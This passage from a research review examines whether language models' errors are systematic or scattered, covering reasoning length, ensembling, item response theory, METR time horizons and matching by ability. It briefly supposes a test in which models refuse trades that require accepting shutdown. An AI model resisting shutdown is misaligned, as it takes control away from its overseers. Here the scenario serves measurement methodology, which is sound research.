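Each half contains only about 15 attempts per question, while in the team's check with o3-mini, the estimates settled at around 30 attempts. The halves are about the same size, so the small sample should affect both about equally and can't easily explain a large gap.

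However, the half with longer reasoning may be more scattered because of the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument may make only one or two of the four answers plausible, while a longer argument can make a case for almost any of them. Attempts with more reasoning would then reach a wider range of answers, whichever model produced them.

The nearly identical Qwen3 curves fit this explanation, because models of very different ability show about the same scatter at a given length. The frontier models fit it less well, because their slopes differ between families on the same GPQA questions. If the questions alone determined the effect, the slopes would likely be similar, unless some models use more words for the same argument. The explanation also fits SWE-bench less naturally, because SWE-bench has no fixed list of answers, although a longer series of edits creates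 more ways to break a program.

Besides, an argument with a subtle mistake may seem plausible to a weak model but not to a strong one. So even if questions differ in how many plausible arguments they allow, the scatter in a model's errors would still depend partly on how well it rejects bad arguments. The objection mainly weakens the claim that longer thinking makes a model less coherent. It affects the claim that errors on long attempts are more scattered in practice much less, because that claim is only about correlation.

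An attempt may also run long because it is going badly. A model whose first approach works will finish quickly, while one that hits a contradiction may try several more and settle on whichever looks best. The same trouble would then make the attempt longer and the answers more varied.

### Reasoning budgets and averaged answers

Researchers can test whether reasoning length itself causes scatter by changing how much a model reasons. Hägele and colleagues did this with the reasoning budgets that companies offer users. They used low, medium and high settings for the OpenAI models and five limits between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

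Larger reasoning budgets mostly lowered error-incoherence, so the gap between short and long attempts probably comes from whatever makes some attempts run long, not from the length itself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies don't publish how these budgets work, and a higher setting may change how a model reasons as well as how much. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets backtrack and correct themselves more effectively. To look for signs of this, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to its length, but found no clear relation with error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, reasoning with more "Wait"s had higher error-incoherence, which would be odd if the word marked successful correction.

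A more direct way to reduce variance is ensembling, which means averaging several answers to the same question. o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and the answers were averaged in sets of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the set while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell too. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.2 for single answers, error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging ten answers lowers variance to 0.02 and error-incoherence to 0.09.

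This matters when comparing models, because what counts as one attempt is partly a design choice. A product that privately drafts ten answers and returns their average will look far more coherent than the same model answering once. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for an AI acting in the world, because it can't go back and take an action ten times.

### Why attempts might drift apart

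The forum post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers a possible reason why errors would scatter more in long attempts. It proposes that information from early in a task loses its influence after thousands of tokens of other work, so the model would have the right goal but lose track of it. The post distinguishes this from failing to look for relevant information and from having wrong values, and predicts that only losing track of the goal should become more common as attempts get longer. It suggests testing this by repeating the relevant instructions just before the decision and seeing whether the model corrects itself, but gives no data. Its explanation is more convincing for coding, where instructions can be very far from the decision, than for a multiple-choice question a few lines long.

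*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines repeated attempts at long tasks by 11 families of frontier models. Successful attempts at a task tend to use tools in a similar sequence. The paper measures how closely each attempt follows that common path and finds that unsuccessful attempts drift away from it gradually, instead of failing through a single early mistake. Concluding that the drift causes the failure assumes that differences between runs are pure chance. How closely a model follows the path varies little between attempts on tasks where it always succeeds, moderately where it always fails, and most where it sometimes succeeds. When models are compared on the same tasks, variation will therefore be largest in whichever model is just good enough to succeed occasionally, which may be a large model on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks.

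### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

In the tests above, nobody knows what goal, if any, a model is pursuing. Hägele and colleagues also built a setting where the goal is known, by training small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

The function has four inputs and a single lowest point. It curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the search harder. At each step, the program moves a fixed distance of 0.005 in the estimated direction of steepest descent. The team recorded 20,000 such searches of 4,096 steps each and wrote the positions and moves as strings of digits. The networks learned to predict the next move from the current position, just as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. In the test, each network started from 4,096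 different positions and took 2,048 steps from each, following its own predictions. Bias and variance describe how far the end points were from the lowest point.

Larger networks predicted the moves better, and their searches ended closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so the errors of larger networks were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Unlike in the language-model results, error-incoherence rose with size throughout, with no separate pattern for easy tasks.

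However, variance means something different in this experiment. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so repeating a search from the same starting position would have led to the same end point. The variance comes from differences between starting positions. A network that goes slightly too far left from one position and slightly too far right from another counts as incoherent here, even if it makes the same error every time it starts from a given position. The closest equivalent in the MMLU experiment would be differences between questions rather than between attempts at one question.

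The program's fixed step length may also make variance a larger share of the error in the largest networks. Because the program can only move 0.005 at a time, it can't settle exactly on the lowest point and keeps stepping back and forth across it. A network that imitated the program perfectly would do the same, ending up on one side or the other depending on where it started. Its small remaining error would probably be almost all variance, so error-incoherence should approach 1 as the imitation improves.

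Another limit is that the experiment has only one objective, and every training example points to it. The networks could fail to reach the lowest point, but they had no competing goal to learn. The critic therefore thinks the result is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would pursue the wrong goal. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the faster fall in bias is some evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence is. In a reply on the same page, Sohl-Dickstein defended extrapolating from small systems. He pointed out that patterns in how error falls with size have often held from toy systems to capable models, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

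### How Sohl-Dickstein sums up the results

In the same reply under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, Sohl-Dickstein counted three settings that compare more and less intelligent systems. He saw a robust positive link between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of them and a mixed result in the third. He concluded that greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce the incoherence of errors on fixed tasks", while the link between task length and error-incoherence is "extremely robust". He therefore expects smarter models doing more complex tasks to make more incoherent errors.

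The count of two out of three misrepresents the evidence on language models. The two positive settings are the 2023 survey, which held no task fixed, and the small networks that imitate an optimiser. The mixed result comes from Qwen3, the only one of the three settings that tests language models on fixed tasks. He concludes only that scale doesn't reliably make errors more coherent, which is more cautious than the count and fits the data better. His forecast holds only if the tasks people give to stronger models are also long for those models. A task that takes Sonnet 4 a hundred actions might take a stronger successor twenty.

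### Do other studies find scattered errors?

Several later studies ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, and many found that errors were more systematic than the length result might suggest. They didn't compare model sizes within a family, so they can't replicate the Qwen3 trend, but they help show when errors repeat.

The clearest evidence comes from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), in which models had to follow paths in an image and report a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw all 300 images three times. When two runs on the same image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% of cases for Kimi-K3, 46.5% for GPT-5.4 and 74.3% for GLM-4.6V. Random mistakes would almost never match among so many possible sequences, so a large part of the error must come from something the model does the same way each time.

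*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models and counts how many different sequences of actions each model used on the same task. Models were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. The paper names task difficulty as the main confound. On hard tasks, the relation reversed for three of the four models under the more lenient of the paper's scoring methods. Models behaved consistently in 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, and 52 of these ended in answers marked wrong, some because of the scoring. Models therefore repeated the same failure on many hard tasks, so difficulty doesn't always lead to scattered errors.

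*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in templates for questions that models nearly always answer correctly. The failures clustered on a small subset of the numbers, and this pattern became clearer as the researchers drew more answers for each number. That fits the Qwen3 result that large models' few remaining errors on easy questions look systematic.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, concludes that an "overwhelming majority" of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. It gives agents two sets of documents for each question and compares how often the second answer is wrong when the first was wrong with how often it is wrong when the first was right. A ratio of 1 would mean the two errors are unrelated. The ratios were 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for Gemini.

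But large ratios can arise from difficulty alone. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions twice and never holds a false belief. Each time, it has a 50% chance of a mistake on 200 hard questions and a 1% chance on the other 800. It gets about 108 questions wrong the first time, and about 50 of those (46%) wrong again. Of the 892 it gets right the first time, it gets about 58 (6.5%) wrong the second time. The ratio of these two rates is 7.1, slightly above GPT-5.5's, although every mistake is due to chance. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, more than half of this agent's error is variance. To find out whether an agent repeats a false belief, researchers have to check whether it gives the same wrong answer twice, as the study of visual paths did.

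## What changes when tasks are scaled to each model's ability?

When a weak model and a strong one get the same tasks, the tasks are harder for the weak one. In an ability-relative comparison, each model instead gets tasks matched to its ability, such as tasks it solves half the time. To choose those tasks, researchers need to measure model ability and task difficulty on the same scale.

### Item response theory

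Exam designers have used such a scale for decades. It comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability and b is difficulty. The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the formula gives exactly 50%. This constructed example uses a = 1:

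| Difficulty of the question (b) | Weak model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |

A same-task comparison uses both models' results from one row, while an ability-relative comparison uses the weak model's results at difficulty 0 and the strong model's results at difficulty 2.

Researchers can't observe a model's ability θ or a question's difficulty b directly. They collect many models' right and wrong answers to the same questions, and a program finds the values that best fit those answers. A question gets a high difficulty if only the models that do well overall get it right. The answers determine only the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero.

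Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to build tests that adapt to each model. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models, then tested other models one question at a time. After each answer, a program updated its estimate of the model's ability and picked the question with the highest Fisher information, which measures how much the next answer would sharpen that estimate. For this formula, the information is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, and one with an 88% chance provides 0.105. Stronger models therefore get harder questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar procedure that chooses at random among the five most informative questions,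 which stops one type of question from dominating the test.

Adaptive tests can measure a model's ability with few questions. Hofmann and colleagues checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, their predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an existing method using the same number. But they didn't study whether the models' errors were consistent.

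Their design would still help a study of coherence because they estimated question difficulty without using the six models under test or models related to them. By contrast, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the reasoning length of a model that was itself in the comparison. Adaptive selection also tends to avoid wrong answer keys, because it rarely picks questions with low discrimination, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of these were mislabelled. However, questions that strong models get wrong through a shared bias also have low discrimination, so an adaptive test would tend to skip those too.

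Another drawback is that the selected questions are informative rather than typical. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a model's pass rate on them need not match its pass rate on the whole benchmark. Similarly, its errors on questions near the limit of its ability may not resemble its errors on easier or harder ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers a compromise in which all models get the same fixed set of informative questions. This set may measure some models less accurately because it includes questions that are too easy or too hard for them.

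Matching tasks to ability also depends on accurate difficulty estimates. Estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on the large samples of people who take exams, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). The method also cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has solved, so in *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) dropped such tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark.

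### Time horizons as a ready-made scale

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It runs each model on the same tasks several times and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

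METR set out the underlying formula in a March 2026 post:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's horizon. The formula has the same form as the item response formula, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR gives each model its own slope, β, whereas the two-parameter formula gives each question its own slope, a.

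METR's January 2026 table lists a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. A comparison scaled to ability would therefore test Sonnet on one-hour tasks and Opus on tasks of more than five hours. If β were 0.6 for both models, Opus would solve 73% of the one-hour tasks and Sonnet 27% of the 320-minute ones, so if both were given the same tasks, at either length, their success rates would differ by 23 percentage points.

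These horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for Sonnet and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus, so tasks matched to Opus's ability could be anywhere from about three to twelve hours long. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, still more than four times Sonnet's.

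The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR expected 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite to take people eight hours or more, but it had measured times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR's analysis in March suggested that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. For a task estimated at eight hours, that means between two and 32 hours.

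In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than about 30 hours. For a model with a horizon beyond 16 hours, researchers can't use this suite to find tasks that it reliably solves about half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

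### Does human time track difficulty for models?

Measuring difficulty by human time assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating difficulty only from the models' successes and failures, then comparing it with human time. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose almost linearly with estimated difficulty, and a linear fit explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

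*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) suggests a weaker link, with a correlation of only about 0.42 between estimated difficulty and human time on 1,676 tasks. METR's tasks take people from seconds to more than a day, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. Two tasks that each take a person about an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both multiply the time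 by ten. If a researcher gave one model 4-minute tasks and a somewhat stronger model 20-minute tasks, the two sets would be about equally hard. The comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 avoids this problem because both models' horizons are above 30 minutes.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. One of the researchers behind the measure says in a January 2026 METR post that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. An hour of human work therefore doesn't reflect the same difficulty for a model in every field, so researchers would have to match models separately for each kind of task.

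Researchers can also put models on one scale without measuring how long tasks take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, but a score on such a scale is harder to interpret than a number of hours.

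### Three different questions

There are at least three ways to ask whether a larger model's errors are more coherent. Researchers can compare models on the same tasks, on tasks that each model solves equally often, or on the tasks that people give each model in practice. This invented example gives each model's error-incoherence (variance/error) on tasks that it either passes or fails:

| Comparison | Small model | Large model | More coherent errors |
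|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | One-hour tasks: 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 | One-hour tasks: 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 | Large model |
| Same success rate | One-hour tasks: 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 | Five-hour tasks: 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 | Neither |
| Tasks in practice | 15-minute tasks: 0.04/0.20 = 0.20 | Five-hour tasks: 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 | Small model |

The small model solves 50% of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute ones. The large model solves 80% of the one-hour tasks and 50% of the five-hour ones. In this example, people use the small model for short jobs and the large one for long jobs. The models are the same in every row, but the large one can look more, equally or less coherent than the small one, depending on which tasks each gets.

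Mazeika and colleagues mostly ask the same-task question, because every model chooses between outcomes from the same list of 500. But their program concentrates on pairs that a model seems to value about equally, so their comparison is a little like an adaptive test. Hägele and colleagues also ask the same-task question when they give every Qwen3 model identical questions, as does the forum critic who disputes their results. But Hägele and colleagues' forecast that more capable AIs will take on harder tasks and fail more incoherently is about what happens in practice. The 2023 survey was closer to practice too, since its rankers had to imagine what each entity usually does.

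Neither group matched models by success rate. Matching them this way would help show whether greater capability changes how a model fails at its limits. A company deciding how to supervise an AI instead needs to know which errors occur on the work it actually assigns, because its staff will have to deal with them.

A forecast of how coherent models will be in practice also depends on which tasks people give them. If people always choose tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the tasks will get longer as models improve, but the success rate will stay the same. The forecast then requires comparing models at a fixed success rate, with 80% in place of 50%. If people instead become more ambitious and accept more failures, stronger models will work closer to the limit of their ability. Researchers can't determine from benchmarks which of these will happen.

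Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models can complete only much shorter pieces of it. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete internally with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. He uses this to criticize forecasts of very rapid progress. For coherence, it means that the tasks a model is given in practice may be much shorter than its time horizon suggests.

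METR's researchers also warn against equating the two. Their tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a typical job relies on background knowledge and contact with other people. The January 2026 post adds that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon is weak evidence of what a careful user would delegate.

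More open-ended tasks would be closer to practice, but they are harder to score. Newsroom America reports that in one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Measuring bias in such work requires a standard for a correct evaluation, and experts may disagree about that standard. The question about practice is therefore the most relevant to deployment and the hardest to answer with error-incoherence.

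### What matching removes

Matching models by success rate can hide the difference researchers want to measure. On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so any model that solves the task half the time scores 0.5. If researchers test a small and a large model, each only on tasks it solves half the time, they will find no effect of size on error-incoherence, even if one model always fails for the same reason and the other fails in a new way each time.

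Questions with four options leave a little more room. Let m be the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are the same. When a model is right half the time, the Brier version of the measure becomes

error-incoherence = 0.75 − m/4

If all the wrong answers fall on one option, m is 1 and error-incoherence is 0.5. If they are spread evenly over the three wrong options, m is 1/3 and error-incoherence is 0.67. Matched models can therefore differ by at most about 0.17. A model that repeats its wrong answer 90% of the time scores 0.525, and one that repeats it 40% of the time scores 0.65. The KL version is even less useful here, because it is close to 1 on such questions however the wrong answers are distributed.

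Researchers who match models by success would therefore do better to report m itself, because it shows whether the same wrong answer recurs, which is the part of error-incoherence that success doesn't determine. But matched models answer different questions, and some questions have one especially tempting wrong option. If this is more common among the large model's harder questions, that model will repeat its wrong answers more often for a reason unrelated to its goals. Researchers could reduce this problem by removing the options and asking for a free answer, as long as they can still tell whether two wrong answers match.

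Matching groups of tasks to a model's ability controls for difficulty less well than matching individual tasks. A model's METR horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, averaged across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, its error-incoherence on the whole group would be 0.17, because most of its failures came from tasks it never solved. A model with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.5.

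Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. If each run were an independent draw at the success rate that METR's curve predicts, all runs of a model on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agree in 83%. A model succeeds or fails on a particular task much more consistently than the task's length suggests. Tasks with a true 50% chance of success are therefore fairly rare, and a researcher who matches on individual tasks would be studying an unusual minority. Choosing those tasks from a handful of runs also introduces regression to the mean, because some will have looked evenly balanced only by luck.

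Models can really differ in coherence under group matching, but errors in the human times can also create a false difference. Suppose half of the tasks labelled "five hours" really take one hour, and the model solves each 90% of the time. The other half take twenty hours, and it solves each 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0.18. If all the tasks had really taken five hours and the model had solved each one 50% of the time, its error-incoherence would have been 0.5, so the wrong labels make its errors look systematic.

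Matching tasks to models by METR's time estimates could make stronger models look more coherent, because METR knows less about how long the tasks matched to them take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's figure instead of measured human times for 29% of all its tasks, and for 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The groups of tasks matched to the strongest models are therefore the most likely to mix tasks of very different difficulty. Researchers could check for this effect by estimating difficulty from other models' results, as Liu and colleagues do, and seeing whether the difference in coherence remains.

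### When is a preference hard?

These methods depend on right answers, which preferences don't have. Some choices can still be harder than others. In the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues use, a choice is hard when the gap between the values of the two options is small compared with the noise. But researchers estimate that gap from the model's choices, so a difficulty scale built on it is circular. If a model picks a kayak over a horse 55% of the time, the choice will count as hard even if the model was only misreading the options.

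Item response theory avoids this circularity for exam questions by using the answers of other models. That works because the same answer is right for every model. With preferences, disagreement between models doesn't mean that a choice is hard. If five models always choose the kayak and five always choose the horse, their pooled answers split evenly and the choice looks very difficult, even though each model is consistent.

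Researchers could match models by how decisive they are, giving each one pairs that it splits 75% to 25%, but this removes most of what choice coherence measures. Suppose a model picks option A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. If its choices follow one ranking with the same noise on every pair, it must pick A over C about 91% of the time, and it will produce a cycle in about 11% of cases. Every such model has the same cycle rate, whatever its capability, so only departures from a single ranking remain visible. For example, a model that picked A over C just 75% of the time would produce cycles in 19% of cases. As with m on multiple-choice questions, these departures are worth measuring because noise of equal size on every pair can't explain them.

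A better scale would measure difficulty by a difference that researchers know without asking the model, such as a difference in money, lives or hours of work, rather than by fitted values. Suppose a small model picks the larger of two sums 75% of the time when that sum is 20% larger, and a large model does so when it is 2% larger. (With two options, 75% is a natural threshold because it is halfway between guessing and certainty.) Researchers can then give each model pairs that are equally hard for it, and can also compare both models at the same percentage difference.

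Nguyen and Fithian describe a general method they call capability anchoring. Researchers estimate how hard each task is, relate those difficulties to an outside measure, and express each model's ability in the units of that measure. METR uses human time as the outside measure, and for preferences it could be the percentage difference between two sums of money. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking whether the measure predicts difficulty and whether equal steps on it mean the same thing across its whole range. Money could easily fail the second check. The difference between $10 and $20 may be obvious to a model that hardly distinguishes $1,000,010 from $1,000,020, and even equal percentage differences may not be equally hard to judge at every scale. If difficulty barely changed over part of the range, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, two models would look more different than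 they are.

Researchers also learn little about a model's values from choices between two sums of money, because a mistake there probably shows poor comprehension or carelessness. To learn about values, they have to offer different kinds of things, such as a choice between money and a car. They could first find the sum at which each model is indifferent, then ask new questions with sums 10% or 50% above it, so that every model faces choices at comparable distances from its own indifference point. That point still comes from the model's choices, but the distance from it is measured in dollars.

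Many of the outcomes that matter most for AI safety have no such units. For example, a researcher can't make an outcome like "AI systems gain the right to own property" 10% larger. The seven-step ladders in *Incoherent Values?* partly address this, because researchers could treat choices between neighbouring steps as hard and choices between distant steps as easy. But the order doesn't show how far apart the steps are, and the gap between the same two steps may be large in one model's preferences and almost zero in another's.

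## What have studies of people with unequal ability shown about matching?

Psychologists and economists have long compared people of unequal ability. Some of the differences they reported came from how they ran the comparison rather than from the people, and later researchers worked out why. Most of these lessons apply to AI models too, but some of the difficulties don't, because a model can answer the same question a thousand times without remembering its earlier answers.

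### Errors that look like caution

Several studies have found that people with lower scores on intelligence tests avoid risk more. Andersson, Holm and colleagues argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016) that mistakes in choosing can produce this result, and they reversed it by changing the list of choices offered.

The researchers invited a random sample of Danish adults to choose online between two lotteries in each of ten rows. In the first list, the left lottery was fairly safe, with an even chance of 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The right lottery had an even chance of 5 crowns or a larger prize, which grew from 60 crowns in the top row to 220 in the bottom row. Someone who makes no mistakes starts on the left and switches to the right once the prize is big enough, so the researchers used the number of safe choices as a measure of risk aversion.

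A person who cares only about average winnings would switch in the third row of this list and in the sixth row of the second list, which had different sums.

Now suppose that someone picks at random in a share e of the rows and follows their preferences in the rest. If their preferences call for k safe choices out of ten, the expected number is

k(1 − e/2) + (10 − k)(e/2) = k + (5 − k)e

Pure guessing gives five safe choices on average, so mistakes pull everyone's count towards five. Ida and Jonas are invented people who both value a prize of x crowns at x^0.75, close to the average attitude to risk the researchers estimated. Ida makes no mistakes, and Jonas picks at random in 40% of the rows.

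| List | Ida's safe choices | Jonas's safe choices (average) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3.8 |
| Second | 6 | 5.6 |

Jonas and Ida have the same preferences, but Jonas looks more cautious than Ida on the first list and less cautious on the second. If people with lower test scores make more of these mistakes, they will seem to dislike risk on the first list and like it on the second.

Andersson and colleagues reported this reversal in the 2013 working-paper version of the study. They measured ability by how many of 20 visual puzzles a person solved in ten minutes. The correlation between this score and the number of safe choices was −0.073 among 1,756 people on the first list and +0.114 among 1,142 people on the second. Both correlations are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance. The reversal also appeared among the 905 people who switched at least once in both lists, so it doesn't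 come from comparing different people.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the choices from both lists. When they assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy, more able people seemed slightly less risk averse. When they let noise vary with ability, that effect halved and was no longer significant, while noise clearly fell as ability rose. This is weaker evidence than the reversal, because the first estimate was only marginally significant. The same analysis shows that noise can also hide a real difference. Older people chose more noisily, and the researchers had to allow for this before they could detect that older people were less risk averse.

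The title of a later meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, supports the noise explanation. The paper cites an earlier meta-analysis by Lilleholt, which found only a weak link between ability and risk taking in gambles over gains and no link in gambles that involved losses.

The same thing can happen to a weak AI model. Suppose a researcher offers models ten trades, each of which benefits people if the model accepts being switched off, and counts the refusals. A model whose preferences call for two refusals but which answers at random 40% of the time will refuse 3.2 trades on average, so it will seem more attached to staying on than a careful model with the same preferences. If the researcher asks about each trade 25 times and averages the counts, the average will still be 3.2. But if the researcher records the most common answer to each trade,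 the count will almost always be two, because the model gives its preferred answer 80% of the time. This works only if the mistakes are random. A model that favours whichever option comes first would look risk averse on both Danish lists, because both put the safe lottery on the left, and comparing the lists would not expose the bias.

### Tests that separate people unequally

The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied disordered thinking in schizophrenia for almost ten years, but their findings often contradicted one another. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than healthy people on nearly every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly, hoping to find what was specifically wrong. The Chapmans later recalled suspecting that many of these specific deficits, including some they had reported themselves, only reflected the patients' general weakness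 (Chapman and Chapman, 1984, *This Week's Citation Classic*).

The explanation is discriminating power, or how well a test's scores reflect real differences between the people who take it. A test can't show much difference between two groups if nearly everyone scores 95%, or if its questions are so vague that luck decides the answers. In this example, constructed with the item response formula, healthy people have an ability (θ) of 0.5 on all four skills and patients have −0.5, so the patients have no specific deficit.

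| Test | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Healthy people | Patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 | 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Arithmetic, very easy | 1 | −3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Vocabulary, vague questions | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Reasoning, sharp questions | 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 18% | 44 points |

A researcher who gave only the memory and arithmetic tests would conclude that the illness damages memory but spares arithmetic, while one who gave only the memory and reasoning tests would conclude that it mainly damages reasoning.

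In 1973, Chapman and Chapman argued that such artefacts make most studies of this kind hard to interpret. They proposed matching the tests before comparing the groups. The tests should be equally reliable (a reliable test gives people similar scores if they take it again). They should also produce the same distribution of scores and have questions with the same average, spread and distribution of difficulty. The reasoning test above shows why equal averages aren't enough, since healthy people score 62% on both that test and the memory test.

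The Chapmans also recommend using only healthy people to match the tests. Adjusting the tests until patients scored the same on both would hide a real specific deficit along with the artefact. With tests matched on healthy people, a larger gap between patients and healthy people on one test is much better evidence of a specific problem. According to *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits* (Strauss, 2001), common findings of this kind are ambiguous without this matching.

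Measures of AI coherence have the same weakness. In *Incoherent Values?*, for example, most models ordered the steps of a ladder almost perfectly, so their scores on that test could barely differ. The harder test was whether they kept to that order in other choices. If one model is somewhat worse than another at everything, the gap will appear mostly on the harder test and look like a problem specific to coherence. General ability doesn't explain all the results, though, because the weaker Llama 3.1 8B did better than GPT-5.4 on the harder test.

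The Chapmans' remedy is harder to apply to language models. A psychologist can recruit hundreds of healthy people to standardise two tests, whereas a family of models may have only four or five sizes. Running one model a thousand times shows how much its score varies, but not how well the test separates models. Researchers could use many unrelated models as the standard group, but those models may differ in ways that have nothing to do with ability.

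### Same age or same reading level

In studies of children who struggle to read, it can be hard to tell cause from effect. Suppose ten-year-olds who read poorly are also worse than other ten-year-olds at hearing whether two words rhyme. Trouble hearing rhymes might have made reading hard to learn. But reading also trains people to notice the sounds in words, so the children might hear rhymes badly because they have read less.

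The reading-level design tries to separate these explanations by comparing the ten-year-olds with younger children, perhaps aged seven, who read equally well. The psychologists Peter Bryant and Usha Goswami assessed this design in 1986. It is informative in cases where matching by age is not, and the reverse is also true:

| Comparison | Poor readers hear rhymes worse | No difference |
|---|---|---|
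| Children of the same age | Could be a cause or a result of poor reading | Trouble with rhymes probably isn't behind the poor reading |
| Younger children with the same reading level | Reading level can't explain it, so it may be a cause | Ambiguous |

A null result in the last cell is ambiguous because the older children have had three more years of life and schooling. Those years may have made up for a real weakness with rhymes, or the children may have no weakness and hear rhymes about as well as expected for their reading level. Even a positive result doesn't prove that trouble with rhymes causes poor reading, because something else could cause both. Teaching children to hear rhymes and seeing whether their reading improves would be a stronger test.

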